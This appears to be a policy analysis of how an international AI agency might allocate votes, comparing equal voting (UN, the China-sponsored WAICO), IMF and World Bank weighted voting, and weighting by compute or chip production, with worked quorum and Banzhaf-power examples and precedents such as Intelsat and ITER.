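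Before the UN, the League of Nations gave each state one vote in its Assembly but generally required unanimity, so a small state could block a decision but could not join with others to outvote an opponent. The UN Charter kept equal votes in the General Assembly but dropped unanimity. Important questions need two thirds of the members present and voting, and other questions need a simple majority. Large states could accept this because most of the Assembly's resolutions are only recommendations. The UN then grew from 51 members to 193, largely because colonies became independent, and the new members had good reason to defend a rule that gave them the same vote as their former rulers.

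*Voting rights in treaties* (Schouten, Balasubramaniam and Love, 2024) reports that agreements typically give each member state one vote. Some require an accredited representative to cast it in person, which is harder for a small foreign ministry to arrange. Excerpts in the European Union's *Art. 25 Right to vote* (2025) show that the World Health Organization's Pandemic Agreement of 2025 also gives each party one vote, with an exception for regional bodies. Under such an exception, the EU could cast 27 votes in an AI agency on matters within its competence, while the United States would have one. The EU's 27 member states would have had those votes anyway, but those votes would be more likely to decide the result if the EU cast them as a bloc.

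### Why equal votes might suit AI

One argument for equal votes is that AI endangers states that have no say over how developers build it, as Australia found with OpenAI's agent. If votes depended on how much AI a country produced, the states least able to regulate a dangerous system at its source would also have the least influence over the agency.

But equal votes reflect exposure only crudely. A catastrophe could harm about 1.4 billion people in China and about 70,000 in Dominica, yet each country would have one vote. Two thirds of the UN's members could in principle outvote the rest while representing less than a tenth of the world's population. Exposure is a good reason to give every state some voice, but it could equally support votes in proportion to population.

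The argument from legitimacy is partly practical. An agency would need many governments to report data centres, check chip shipments and refuse to host developers who were avoiding limits elsewhere. Governments would presumably cooperate more readily with rules they had helped to make. "Every nation needs a seat at the table," Guterres said in Shanghai in July, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). But a country could have a seat without having an equal vote.

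States without much compute also worry that if compute determined votes, the states that already had it could write rules to keep others from getting it. Equal votes would prevent this and spare the agency a dispute over how to measure capacity. It is less clear that the majority would use its votes to make AI safer. Many governments want cheaper access to models at least as much as they want limits on them, and an agency they controlled might work mostly on access.

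### The World AI Cooperation Organization

The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), sponsored by China, will give its members equal votes. Representatives of 29 states signed the agreement establishing it in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Five more states, including Iran and Vietnam, signed on 31 July, according to the ministry's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026). *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, by SESEC, a European standards office in China, lists 37 signatories: 16 in Asia, 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. Neither the United States nor any EU member is among them. By November the Chinese foreign ministry counted 38 founding members, according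 to the business news outlet Yicai.

WAICO is open to any state. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared its proposed design with 14 other AI governance instruments and institutions shortly before the signing. They found no established body that had universal membership, applied no test of political values and centred its agenda on development. WAICO's functions are all civilian and include training, matching AI suppliers with buyers, and coordinating national strategies and technical standards. The functions listed in the agreement do not include inspecting data centres or halting training runs, so China risks much less by accepting one vote in WAICO than it would in an agency with those powers.

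WAICO has only a secretariat and a Council, in which every member sits. According to Konstantinos Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, Article 7 of the agreement requires at least two thirds of the members to attend. They first seek consensus. If every effort to reach it fails, a proposal needs the votes of two thirds of the members present and voting.

With 29 members, the quorum is 20, because two thirds of 29 is 19.3. If exactly 20 members attend and all vote, a proposal needs 14 votes. Magliveras gives the number as 13, but 13 of 20 is only 65 per cent. Thirteen votes would be enough if one of the 20 abstained, since 13 of 19 is 68 per cent. The next table gives the same calculation for other membership sizes.

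| Members | Quorum | Yes votes needed if only a quorum attends and all vote | Yes votes needed if every member votes | No votes that block if every member votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 | 10 |
| 37 | 25 | 17 | 25 | 13 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 | 13 |

A proposal could pass with the support of fewer than two thirds of the members. In a WAICO of 38 members, 18 states, fewer than half the membership, could pass a proposal at a thinly attended meeting. Abstentions would lower that number further. If every member voted, China would need 12 allies to block a proposal.

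Members must try to reach consensus before anyone can call a vote. If they move to a vote quickly, WAICO will be a majority organisation, but if they keep negotiating for as long as anyone objects, it will in effect run on consensus. According to Magliveras, the agreement does not define the powers of the Council's chairperson, so the rules of procedure will presumably have to settle who decides that efforts to reach consensus have been exhausted.

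### Three states could start it

The agreement enters into force after only three ratifications. Magliveras points out that the quorum would then be two members and that a single vote in favour could carry a decision. The other member present would have to abstain, because one yes out of two votes would be only half.

A more realistic danger is that two of the first three members always agree. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026), and Russia's government accepted it later that month, according to the Russian news site Vesti. If the first members were these two and, say, Laos, China and Russia could meet without Laos or outvote it, since two of three is exactly two thirds. If WAICO had 38 members, they would have two of the 38 votes.

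The first few members could also make decisions that later members would find hard to reverse. The Council approves applications for membership, adopts the financial regulations and sets each member's contribution on a scale that follows the contribution classes of the Universal Postal Union. With 38 members, a group of 13 could block any vote to change these decisions.

The founders of an AI agency could avoid the problem by requiring more ratifications, or by letting the first members take only temporary decisions until, for example, 40 states had joined. Requiring ratification by particular states would be riskier. The treaty banning all nuclear test explosions opened for signature in 1996 but is still not in force, because 44 named states must ratify it and several, including the United States and China, have not done so.

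### Could the majority bind or tax the AI powers?

The main objection to equal votes is that states with no frontier developers could impose limits or taxes on the few that have them. If 150 members voted on a proposed levy on large training runs, 100 yes votes would pass it under a two-thirds rule. The United States and China would need 49 other states to vote with them to block it, even though their companies would pay nearly all of the levy.

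The General Assembly has already outvoted the United States on AI, but with little at stake. In February 2026 it appointed the 40 members of the UN's scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2, with two abstentions. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and China voted in favour. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. The panel went ahead because it didn't need American permission to write reports, but an inspector would need permission to enter an American data centre. Many members did not vote, so the 117 votes were 98 per cent of the yes and no votes but only 61 per cent of the UN's membership. The appointments would have failed if they had required two thirds of all members.

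The UN budget is a closer test of the fear of taxation, because the Assembly decides what each member owes. For 2025 to 2027 it assigned 22 per cent of the regular budget to the United States and about 20 per cent to China, which together have 1 per cent of the votes. In 1985 the US Congress passed a law withholding part of the country's dues unless the UN gave members votes on the budget in proportion to their contributions. The Assembly kept equal votes, but in 1986 it agreed that a smaller committee should first seek consensus on the budget. This gave large contributors a chance to block spending without a change to the Charter.

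A state can also refuse to join. The United States has not joined the International Seabed Authority, which regulates mining on the ocean floor beyond national waters. Forethought attributes this to the Authority's lack of weighted voting, but that explanation is probably too simple, because a 1994 agreement offered the United States a guaranteed council seat and more power to block decisions, and it still did not join. In April 2025 President Donald Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for mining in international waters under American law, without the Authority's approval.

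These cases support the objection in part. A majority can outvote the AI powers on reports and routine spending, and those powers may well complain but stay. The majority probably cannot make them obey an order that seriously hurts their companies or their security, as Maggi and Morelli's model would also suggest. Some treaties reduce the danger by letting a member opt out of a majority decision, but an AI power could then opt out of the limits that matter most.

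### How a large state sways equal votes

Defenders of equal voting can reply that powerful states already have more influence than their one vote implies. In April 2025, for example, members of the International Maritime Organization, the UN body that regulates shipping, voted 63 to 16, with 24 abstentions, to approve a draft scheme to charge ships whose emissions exceeded set limits. They were due to adopt it in October. Before that meeting, the United States threatened countries that supported the scheme with port fees, visa restrictions on ships' crews and sanctions on officials. Saudi Arabia then proposed postponing the decision for a year, and the motion passed 57 to 49, with 21 abstentions.

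The postponement needed only a simple majority, while adoption would have needed two thirds of the treaty parties voting. If the same 106 states had split the same way on adoption, the scheme would have received 49 of the 71 votes it needed. The American side therefore had far more support than it needed to block the scheme. Pressure does not fully explain the result, because oil exporters had opposed the scheme from the start and other governments had doubts about its cost, some of which they might have raised in October anyway. Still, the United States, with one vote, helped to stop a measure that had won 80 per cent of the yes and no votes six months earlier.

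Both AI powers could apply similar pressure in an AI agency. The United States could offer or withhold chips and access to its companies' models. China has promised developing countries AI training and cooperation centres. Veronika Blablová, a researcher quoted in CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), expects WAICO to help China build "a standing constituency for its UN positions" and open channels for Chinese AI. Standards might then spread with Chinese models and infrastructure, however the Council voted. SESEC leaves open whether WAICO will lead to genuine pluralism or, in practice, to the adoption of Chinese-led standards.

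If governments vote as their chip supplier demands, small states are less likely to dominate the agency, but the case for equal votes is also weaker. Equal votes would do little to protect states without compute, and other members would have less reason to regard the result as legitimate. The two AI powers might also press the same countries in opposite directions, which would make the outcome hard to predict.

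Informal influence might not reassure the AI powers either. Blocking the IMO scheme took threats against many countries at once, and Washington would have to assemble a new blocking minority for each decision it opposed. It might accept the risk of losing a vote on a shipping fee, but even one loss could be unacceptable if the vote were on an order to halt its leading AI developers.

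## How does weighted voting work at the IMF and World Bank?

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments that run short of foreign currency, and the World Bank, which lends for development, have used weighted voting since they were founded at the end of the Second World War. Nearly every country belongs to both, including the United States and China, so they are an obvious model for anyone who thinks the AI powers would not join an agency that gave every member an equal vote.

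### Quotas, basic votes and shared directors

Each of the IMF's 191 members has a quota, the amount of money it must be ready to provide. The quota also affects how much a member can borrow and largely determines how many votes it has. A member gets one vote for every 100,000 special drawing rights (SDRs) of quota. The SDR, the IMF's unit of account, is worth a little over a dollar.

A formula suggests each member's quota. It weights GDP at 50 per cent, openness to the world economy at 30 per cent, the variability of a country's foreign receipts at 15 per cent, and its reserves at 5 per cent. The IMF then raises the result to the power of 0.95, which narrows the gaps between members. A country that scores 100 times as high as another gets a suggested quota about 79 times as large. But the formula only guides negotiators, and actual quotas differ substantially from its results.

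Every IMF member has the same number of basic votes, currently about 1,450, in addition to the votes based on its quota. Nauru's quota entitles it to only 28 votes, but basic votes bring its total to 1,480. China's quota is almost 11,000 times Nauru's, but its total of 306,281 votes is only 207 times as large.

Even so, the basic votes of all 191 members add up to about 5.5 per cent of the total, less than China's share. According to *How Western states keep the lead in the World Bank* (Vestergaard and Wade, 2025), basic votes made up more than 10 per cent when the two institutions began, but their share fell as members acquired more quota-based votes. The IMF (2008) agreed to increase basic votes and protect their share from then on.

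The IMF's plenary body, the Board of Governors, is made up of finance ministers and central bankers and usually meets once a year. An Executive Board of 25 directors runs the organisation from week to week. Bretton Woods Project's *IMF and World Bank decision making and governance* (2020) lists eight countries with their own director, including the United States and China. The other countries form constituencies, each of which elects one director to cast its votes as a block.

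Barbados, for example, shares a director with Canada, Ireland and nine other Caribbean states. Canada has about two thirds of the group's votes, so it can choose the director without the others' support. Barbados therefore has a vote in the plenary but little control over how its constituency votes on a loan. Petróczy notes that Leech and Leech (2006) criticised the system for giving too much influence to Belgium and the Netherlands, which led constituencies of their own.

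### From a sixth of the votes to a veto

According to the IMF figures that Petróczy collected, the United States has 16.49 per cent of the votes, Japan 6.14 per cent, China 6.08 per cent and Nauru 0.03 per cent. Whether a member has enough votes to block a decision depends on the majority required. The last column assumes that every member votes.

| Votes needed | Used for | Fewest members that could block |
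|---|---|---|
| More than 50% | Loans and most policies | The nine largest |
| 70% | Some financial decisions | The four largest |
| 85% | Changes in quotas; amendments, which also need three fifths of the members | The United States alone |

The United States can block an IMF amendment alone, because an amendment needs 85 per cent of the votes and the other 190 members have only 83.51 per cent. No other country can do this. Even Japan and China together have only 12.22 per cent, which is too little. Germany, France, Italy, the Netherlands and Belgium have 15.42 per cent and could block an amendment together.

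The United States has let its voting share decline over the decades so that new countries could join and it could pay less, but it has protected its veto, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China's Role in the International Financial Institutions* (2026), a report for the US Congress. A higher threshold for amendments helped protect the veto. IMF amendments originally needed 80 per cent of the votes, but members raised this to 85 per cent in 1978, when the American share was about a fifth. The World Bank made the same change in 1989.

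The United States can veto any change in quotas that would cut its share of the votes to 15 per cent and so end its veto. This only partly explains why China has so few votes. If the IMF gave new quota-based votes only to China, China's share could rise to about 14 per cent before the United States lost its veto. But every other member's share would shrink, and Japan would fall to third place. Vestergaard and Wade, who interviewed more than a dozen directors, staff and observers of the World Bank, found that the obstacles to reform there included Japan's determination to stay ahead of China, American resistance to a larger Chinese share, and European countries' reluctance to give up their seats.

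### How far the votes lag behind the economy

China produced 3.6 per cent of the world's output in 2000 and 17.7 per cent in 2024, measured in current dollars. Its share of IMF votes is about a third of its present share of output. The Congressional Research Service finds that this gap is the largest of any member.

The last substantial correction to voting shares took more than five years to come into force. In 2010 the IMF's Board of Governors approved a reform that doubled total quotas to about SDR 477 billion, moved votes towards emerging economies and made China the third-largest member by votes. The reform depended on an amendment, so it could not take effect without US approval, which Congress did not give until December 2015. The amendment entered into force on 26 January 2016.

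The next quota increase has also stalled, although it would barely change anyone's share of the votes. The Sixteenth General Review of Quotas, which the governors approved in December 2023, would raise every quota by 50 per cent. Members with 85 per cent of total quotas must consent before the increase takes effect. By 30 April 2025, 109 members with 70.22 per cent had consented, according to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent under the 16th GRQ*. The United States has about 17 per cent of quotas, so the increase cannot take effect without its consent.

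In May 2026 the Executive Board extended the deadline by another six months, to 15 November (IMF, *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas*, 2026). In October, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was still seeking approval from Congress (*Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions*, 2026). The American government supports the increase, so the delay comes from the need for domestic approval rather than from a government using its veto. An AI agency would face the same problem if changes to its voting weights needed national ratification.

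According to the Bretton Woods Project's *Spring Meetings 2026 wrap up* (2026), any real shift of votes to China will have to wait for the IMF's Seventeenth Review, which cannot conclude until the US Congress approves the Sixteenth. In April 2026, the IMF's ministerial committee endorsed principles for the Seventeenth Review, under which quota shares should better reflect members' positions in the world economy without hurting the poorest members or changing too much in a single review (IMF, 2026).

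Both AI powers, the United States and China, want a new formula. Pan Gongsheng, the governor of China's central bank, asked in October for a quick agreement on one, with a timetable and a meaningful change in shares, according to the Chinese TMTPost news report *中国人民银行行长潘功胜出席第54届国际货币与金融委员会会议*. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that future reviews should depend on whether the IMF needs more money, and that it has enough. The two governments may well have very different formulas in mind.

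### Power and the best threshold

In 2002 Leech found that the United States' power at the IMF far exceeded its share of the votes, and that the 85 per cent rule severely limited the organisation's ability to act. Leech and Leech later found that restoring basic votes to their 1946 level would help poorer countries but leave the United States with outsized power. Petróczy, who summarises both studies, uses newer data to ask which threshold would bring each member's power closest to its share of the votes.

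She calculated the Banzhaf index of all 191 members at every threshold from 50 to 87 per cent. Members' power matched their vote shares most closely at 58 or 59 per cent, depending on how she measured the gap. At 58 per cent, the United States has 16.93 per cent of the power, close to its 16.49 per cent of the votes, and no member's power differs from its vote share by more than about 3 per cent of that share. The table shows how much worse the match is at the thresholds the IMF uses most.

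| | United States | Japan | China | India | Nauru |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of votes | 16.49% | 6.14% | 6.08% | 2.63% | 0.03% |
| Share of power at a 50% threshold | 23.26% | 5.54% | 5.49% | 2.43% | 0.03% |
| Share of power at an 85% threshold | 2.90% | 2.90% | 2.90% | 2.73% | 0.05% |

The last row shows how misleading the index can be. It gives the United States and China equal power at the 85 per cent threshold, although only the United States has a veto. Random votes rarely reach 85 per cent, and when they do, the margin is usually so narrow that every large member is needed. Real governments negotiate before voting, so 190 members could plausibly agree on a reform that China opposes and pass it at the 85 per cent threshold, but they could not pass a reform that the United States opposed.

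Assuming that members vote at random also exaggerates American power at a 50 per cent threshold. Small members' votes tend to cancel out, so one large block often decides the result. In Petróczy's example, a member with 20 per cent of the votes has 97.7 per cent of the power when 200 equal members share the rest. Her result is most useful as a warning to negotiators who argue over vote shares and give little thought to the threshold. It does not show that 58 per cent is best in any broader sense, since it takes the existing vote shares as the goal. Random proposals would also pass only 26 per cent of the time at that threshold, compared with about half the time under a simple majority.

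### Bargaining without a vote

Directors at both institutions rarely vote. At the World Bank, according to Vestergaard and Wade, the president chairs the board, listens to the discussion and decides whether there is a consensus. But everyone in the room knows how many votes each speaker has, and Vestergaard and Wade's interviewees said this plainly shaped negotiations.

Voting weight does not fully determine influence. Vestergaard and Wade write that a forceful director can have more influence than the constituency's votes suggest, and that Japan's directors have often had less. The Congressional Research Service also cites several studies suggesting that US allies get more favourable IMF programmes, which points to influence outside the boardroom. Still, the interviews are reasonable evidence that voting weights matter even when no formal vote is taken. The formal voting rule would therefore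 matter even in an AI agency that promised to work by consensus.

### Shares at the World Bank and the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank

At the World Bank's main lending arm, each country's votes depend on its shares in the arm's capital, plus basic votes like those at the IMF. The formula for each country's target shareholding gives 80 per cent of the weight to GDP and 20 per cent to contributions to the Bank's fund for the poorest countries. A country can therefore earn a larger share by contributing more to that fund. The United States has 16.05 per cent of the votes, enough to block an amendment, which needs 85 per cent.

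The Bank reviews its members' shareholdings every five years, but the results do not automatically change their votes. In the latest review, 45 of 189 members had smaller shareholdings than the formula suggested and 144 had larger ones, according to the Development Committee's *Report to Governors at the Spring Meetings on the 2025 Shareholding Review* (2026). Issuing new shares requires 75 per cent of the votes, and after examining 17 simulations, the directors did not have enough support to do so. Any existing shareholder can also resist dilution, because each has a right to buy enough new shares to keep its proportion.

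Low-income countries have 2 per cent of the votes. One simulation raised basic votes from 5.55 to 8 per cent of the total. This would have increased the smallest members' votes by more than 40 per cent, while the US share would have fallen only to about 15.6 per cent, enough to keep its veto. The proposal still failed to get the 85 per cent of votes it needed.

Many observers saw China's frustration with its voting share as one reason it led the creation of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB), which opened in 2016 without the United States. China has 26.4 per cent of the votes there. The AIIB's most important decisions need 75 per cent of the votes and two thirds of the members, so China can block them alone. Its share exceeds the blocking threshold by 1.4 percentage points, almost the same margin as the United States has at the IMF.

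Britain and the Netherlands joined the AIIB with about 3 and 1 per cent of the votes, as Forethought notes, so at least some American allies will accept a Chinese veto in a lending body. But Canada suspended its participation after the bank's former communications director, a Canadian, alleged in 2023 that the Chinese Communist Party dominated it.

### Is a lender a good model for an AI agency?

The usual justification for weighted votes is that countries should have a say over money in proportion to how much they contribute. The largest shareholders provide most of the money, while countries with fewer votes do most of the borrowing and accept the loan conditions. An AI agency would instead restrain its largest members, so copying the IMF's voting system would give the states it most needed to regulate the most votes on how strict the regulation should be.

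The IMF does try to influence its largest members through surveillance, its regular review of members' economic policies. Surveillance is a closer parallel to an AI agency than lending is, but a less encouraging one. In October 2026 Bessent wanted the IMF to look harder at exchange rates and "non-market policies", a common American complaint about China. Pan wanted closer scrutiny of fiscal risks in the major advanced economies. Each government mainly wanted the IMF to be tougher on others. The IMF also has little leverage over a country that does not need a loan.

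Forethought suggests that weighted voting may be acceptable only in lending bodies, or where members contribute a lot of money, and that a joint project to build AI would probably meet the second condition. An inspectorate would be much cheaper to run, and the AI powers' most valuable contribution to it would be access to their data centres and compliance with its decisions. They could demand extra votes in return, since the agency would achieve little without their cooperation. That gives other states a good reason to agree, but it does not make the extra votes fair in the way that creditors' control over their own money might be.

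IMF weights would also give the two AI powers very different blocking power. If an order to halt needed 85 per cent of the votes, the United States could block it alone, while China would need allies with another 9 per cent. A threshold of 94 per cent would give China a veto, but also Japan and any group with more than 6 per cent of the votes. If votes were proportional to GDP, both AI powers would have a veto at 85 per cent, so China would have a strong reason to reject the IMF's present weights. Under a simple majority, the two countries could not block an order even together, with 22.57 per cent of the votes.

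Whatever the weights measured, they would probably go out of date faster in AI than in banking. The founders could have them recalculated every two years and let the new figures take effect unless a large majority objected. This would avoid the World Bank's problem, in which members agree on a formula but cannot agree to apply it. A state with barely enough votes to block decisions would be hard to persuade, because it could lose its veto in a routine recalculation.

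## Could votes be weighted by computing power, chip production or investment?

An AI agency could weight votes by a measure tied to AI, such as how much compute a country has, how many chips it makes or how much its companies invest. The IMF's quotas, by comparison, mostly measure the size of economies. Weighting by AI measures would roughly match votes to each state's ability to cause harm and to carry out the agency's decisions. But the measures favour very different countries, so the choice between them would largely determine who controls the agency.

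### Five possible measures

Analysts usually express compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia's H100 chips that would give the same performance. The table compares this measure with four others.

| Measure | Who gains | How the agency could check it | Which country counts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed compute | The United States | Sales and customs records, power use, inspections | The host of the data centre or the owner's home country |
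| AI chips fabricated | Taiwan; South Korea if memory chips count | Output records from a small number of factories | The factory's location or the designer's home country |
| Chip-making equipment | The Netherlands, Japan and the United States | Sales records from a few manufacturers | The place of assembly or the source of the parts |
| AI investment | The United States | Company accounts, with disputes over what counts as AI | The investor's home country or the recipient's |
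| Budget contributions | Whoever pays | The agency's own accounts | The state that pays |

Chip production would be fairly easy to count but very hard to turn into votes. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Taiwan is not a UN member, and China claims it. China would not accept an agency in which Taiwan had the most votes, and the United States would not let China cast Taiwan's votes. Crediting each chip to the country where its designer is based would avoid this problem, but most of the votes would go to the United States, where Nvidia has its headquarters.

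Weighting votes by the production of chipmaking equipment would favour the Netherlands, because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. States that can cut off the supply of chips or machines have leverage over AI, which is an argument for giving them extra votes. But they also profit when other countries build more data centres, so they might be reluctant to support limits.

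Weighting votes by investment would produce the widest gap between the AI powers. Private AI investment in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, according to *US vs China*, a website that draws on Stanford's figures. These totals leave out government spending, so they probably understate China's total investment.

Weighting votes by budget contributions would almost close the gap between the United States and China. Under the UN's scale, the United States would have 22 per cent of the votes and China about 20. But the agency would need to fix each member's contribution, or states could buy votes very cheaply. If the agency cost $500 million a year to run, a state could buy 10 per cent of the votes for $50 million, a tiny fraction of the price of a large data centre.

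### Whose chips are they?

Since 2022, 72 per cent of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States, about 10 per cent in China and about 18 per cent in all other countries combined, according to *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of estimates from the independent research group Epoch AI. These are the newest national figures, and they rely on customs records. The Chinese figure includes chips that China makes itself.

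China's voting weight would depend heavily on how computing power is measured. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news article on Epoch's data, reports that China has about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips but only about 10 per cent of the compute, because its chips are weaker on average. By electrical power, China's share is about 11 per cent, according to Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*. A treaty that allocated votes by number of chips would give China nearly twice as many votes as one that allocated them by performance.

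Smuggling makes the count less certain. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total compute. Chinese trade records show $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, but Malaysian records show only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. If votes depended on declared compute, China would have to choose between hiding the smuggled chips and declaring them to gain votes. The United States would probably object to rewarding breaches of its export controls.

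Inspecting only the biggest sites would leave most computing power uncounted. In July 2026, more than 60 very large data centres, some still under construction, had capacity equal to just 27 per cent of the world's deployed AI compute (Liang, 2026, *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*). The agency might also use technical methods for locating chips, which American policymakers increasingly favour for catching smugglers (Tavenner, 2026, *Should We Track AI Chips?*).

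Even a perfect count would not settle which state should get the votes. Suppose a Chinese company trains a model on chips that an American company owns and runs in Malaysia. Malaysia could claim the votes because it hosts the chips, the United States because its company owns them, and China because its company uses them. Such arrangements matter because most frontier developers do not own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) also warns that cloud services separate a machine's location from its users.

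Counting by location or by ownership makes little difference for the United States. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and other American companies would add to that. The choice matters more for smaller countries. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) counts the positions that countries occupy in the AI supply chain, from materials to finished models. Companies based in Switzerland had nine positions, but Swiss territory hosted only one. Vietnamese companies had one, while Vietnam's territory hosted four. Liu and Turobov add that neither kind of link proves that a government has control.

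Members of the International Maritime Organization had a similar dispute. Its founding treaty reserved at least eight of the 14 seats on its safety committee for the "largest ship-owning nations". In 1959 the members did not elect Liberia and Panama, whose registered fleets ranked third and eighth, because foreigners owned most of the ships. The International Court of Justice advised in 1960, by nine votes to five, that the largest ship-owning nations were those with the most registered tonnage.

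Location seems the better test for an AI agency, because the host government can let inspectors into a data centre or cut off its electricity. But a location test would allow a country to gain votes by attracting foreign data centres, much as Liberia and Panama attracted ships.

### Compute votes in an agency of twelve

Suppose the agency has twelve members. The United States has 72 per cent of the members' combined compute, China has 10 per cent and ten other states have 1.8 per cent each (in reality, these ten shares would be unequal). If votes are proportional to compute, the United States can pass anything alone, even under a two-thirds rule, and the other members have no power.

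Two formulas would reduce the gap. The first gives each member votes in proportion to the square root of its compute. The square roots of 72, 10 and 1.8 are 8.49, 3.16 and 1.34, and the square roots for all twelve members add up to 25.06, so the United States gets 8.49 / 25.06, or 33.9 per cent of the votes. The second divides half of the votes equally and the other half in proportion to compute, so the United States gets 4.2 per cent from the equal half and 36 per cent from the other, or 40.2 per cent in total.

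| Formula | United States | China | Each of the other ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to compute | 72% | 10% | 1.8% |
| Square root of compute | 33.9% | 12.6% | 5.4% |
| Half equal, half by compute | 40.2% | 9.2% | 5.1% |

Penrose recommended weighting countries' votes by the square root of their population so that every citizen would have the same indirect influence. That argument does not apply to chips. For compute, taking the square root is only a way to greatly narrow the gaps between countries.

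The two formulas look similar but distribute power very differently. The next table shows each member's share of power as measured by the Banzhaf index, which assumes that members vote at random.

| Formula | Votes needed | United States | China | Each other state | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square root | More than half | 45.2% | 9.3% | 4.5% | 0.50 |
| Square root | Two thirds | 30.3% | 19.9% | 5.0% | 0.25 |
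| Half equal | More than half | 90.2% | 0.9% | 0.9% | 0.50 |
| Half equal | Two thirds | 32.5% | 12.2% | 5.5% | 0.30 |

If half of the votes are shared equally and a simple majority decides, the United States needs any two of the other eleven members to pass a proposal. It makes no difference whether China is one of them, so China has no more power than the smallest state. To pass a proposal that the United States opposes, ten of the other eleven must vote in favour. The United States would have about nine tenths of the power under this rule, although the formula seems generous to small states.

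Under a two-thirds rule, the United States has a veto with either formula. With square roots, its share is 33.9 per cent, barely above the third needed to block a decision. If one more state with as much compute as each of the ten joined, the American share would fall to 32.1 per cent and the United States would lose its veto. American negotiators would presumably ask for a higher threshold or a guaranteed minimum share.

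The choice of data could also determine whether the United States and China have enough votes to run the agency together. In May 2025 Epoch AI put the American share of the performance of the world's AI computing clusters at about three quarters and China's at 15 per cent. If the United States has 75 per cent, China 15 per cent and ten other states 1 per cent each, the square-root formula gives the United States 38.4 per cent of the votes, China 17.2 per cent and each of the others 4.4 per cent. The half-equal formula gives them 41.7, 11.7 and 4.7 per cent. Together the United States and China have a majority under both formulas. With the newer shares, they fall just short of a majority under both and need a third state. The two sets of estimates use different methods, so the change does not show that China's share fell by a third in 18 months.

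### Intelsat and ITER

The closest precedent for tying votes to a technology is Intelsat, the international organisation that set up the first global system of communications satellites. The United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded it in 1964 under interim agreements. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how each member's votes depended on its use of the system, which the founders first estimated from international telephone traffic. They also counted domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, which raised the American share because calls to Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico qualified. The United States began with 60.1 per cent of the votes.

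Existing members' shares of the vote fell as new members joined, but the newcomers could never have more than 17 per cent in total, which guaranteed the United States at least 50.5 per cent. However, fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5 percentage points. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5 points between them, so the United States needed some European support. For some of these decisions, including the budget and satellite launches, the margin fell to 8.5 points if members had not agreed after 60 days, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them permanently.

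In the twelve-member example with votes proportional to compute, a margin of 12.5 points would require the United States to win support from either seven of the ten smaller states, or China and two of them. At 8.5 points, it would need five of the smaller states or China alone. The rule would give other members some influence over American proposals, but none of them could pass anything the United States opposed.

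The Americans accepted less power later in return for a quick agreement and early control. All sides expected the American technological lead to shrink. When permanent agreements took effect in 1973, they capped the American share at 40 per cent, however much the United States used the system. According to Forethought, a substantive decision by the new Board of Governors needed either two thirds of the weighted votes or the support of all but three governors, so the United States could block a decision only if at least three others joined it.

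The same bargain may be harder to strike over AI, because the American lead in compute appears to be growing. According to 何, the United States took 78 per cent of new compute in the first half of 2026, compared with 72 per cent since 2022. It would therefore have less reason than in 1964 to accept fewer votes later in exchange for more at the start.

Weighting votes by use also suited Intelsat better than it would suit an AI agency. Intelsat's members wanted more traffic on the satellites, and each had to invest in proportion to its use, so extra votes came with extra costs. The 1971 agreement (published by JAXA, Japan's space agency) based each governor's vote on the part of the investment share that came from listed services, such as international public telecommunications. An AI agency may want to limit what earns votes, such as computing power. The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat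 and launched a rival, Intersputnik, which remained small and did Intelsat little harm. If China stayed out of an AI agency, the harm would be far greater, because a limit on training works only if every frontier developer obeys it.

ITER, an international project to build an experimental fusion reactor, weights votes by members' contributions. Forethought puts the European Union's share of the vote at 45.6 per cent and the shares of China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States at about 9.1 per cent each. ITER is therefore a rare case where the United States and China have accepted equal weighted votes and a much smaller share than another member. Under a simple majority, the EU and any one partner could outvote the other five.

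But ITER requires unanimity for its budget, changes in cost-sharing, new members, amendments and the choice of director-general. The United States and China can each block any of these decisions, so weighted voting posed little risk to them. ITER also only builds a reactor and cannot restrict what its members do elsewhere. It is decent evidence that rivals will pay for votes in a joint project, but weak evidence that they would let such votes bind their own industries.

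### Rewarding what the agency may need to limit

Weighting votes by compute would reward members for building up the computing power that the agency might have to restrict. In the twelve-member example, if one of the ten smaller states doubled its compute from 1.8 to 3.6 units, its share of the votes would rise from 1.8 to 3.5 per cent if votes were proportional to compute, from 5.4 to 7.4 per cent under the square-root formula, and from 5.1 to 5.9 per cent under the half-equal formula. Both compromises weaken the link between votes and compute, but a small state that adds compute gains slightly more in percentage points under the square-root formula than under proportional voting.

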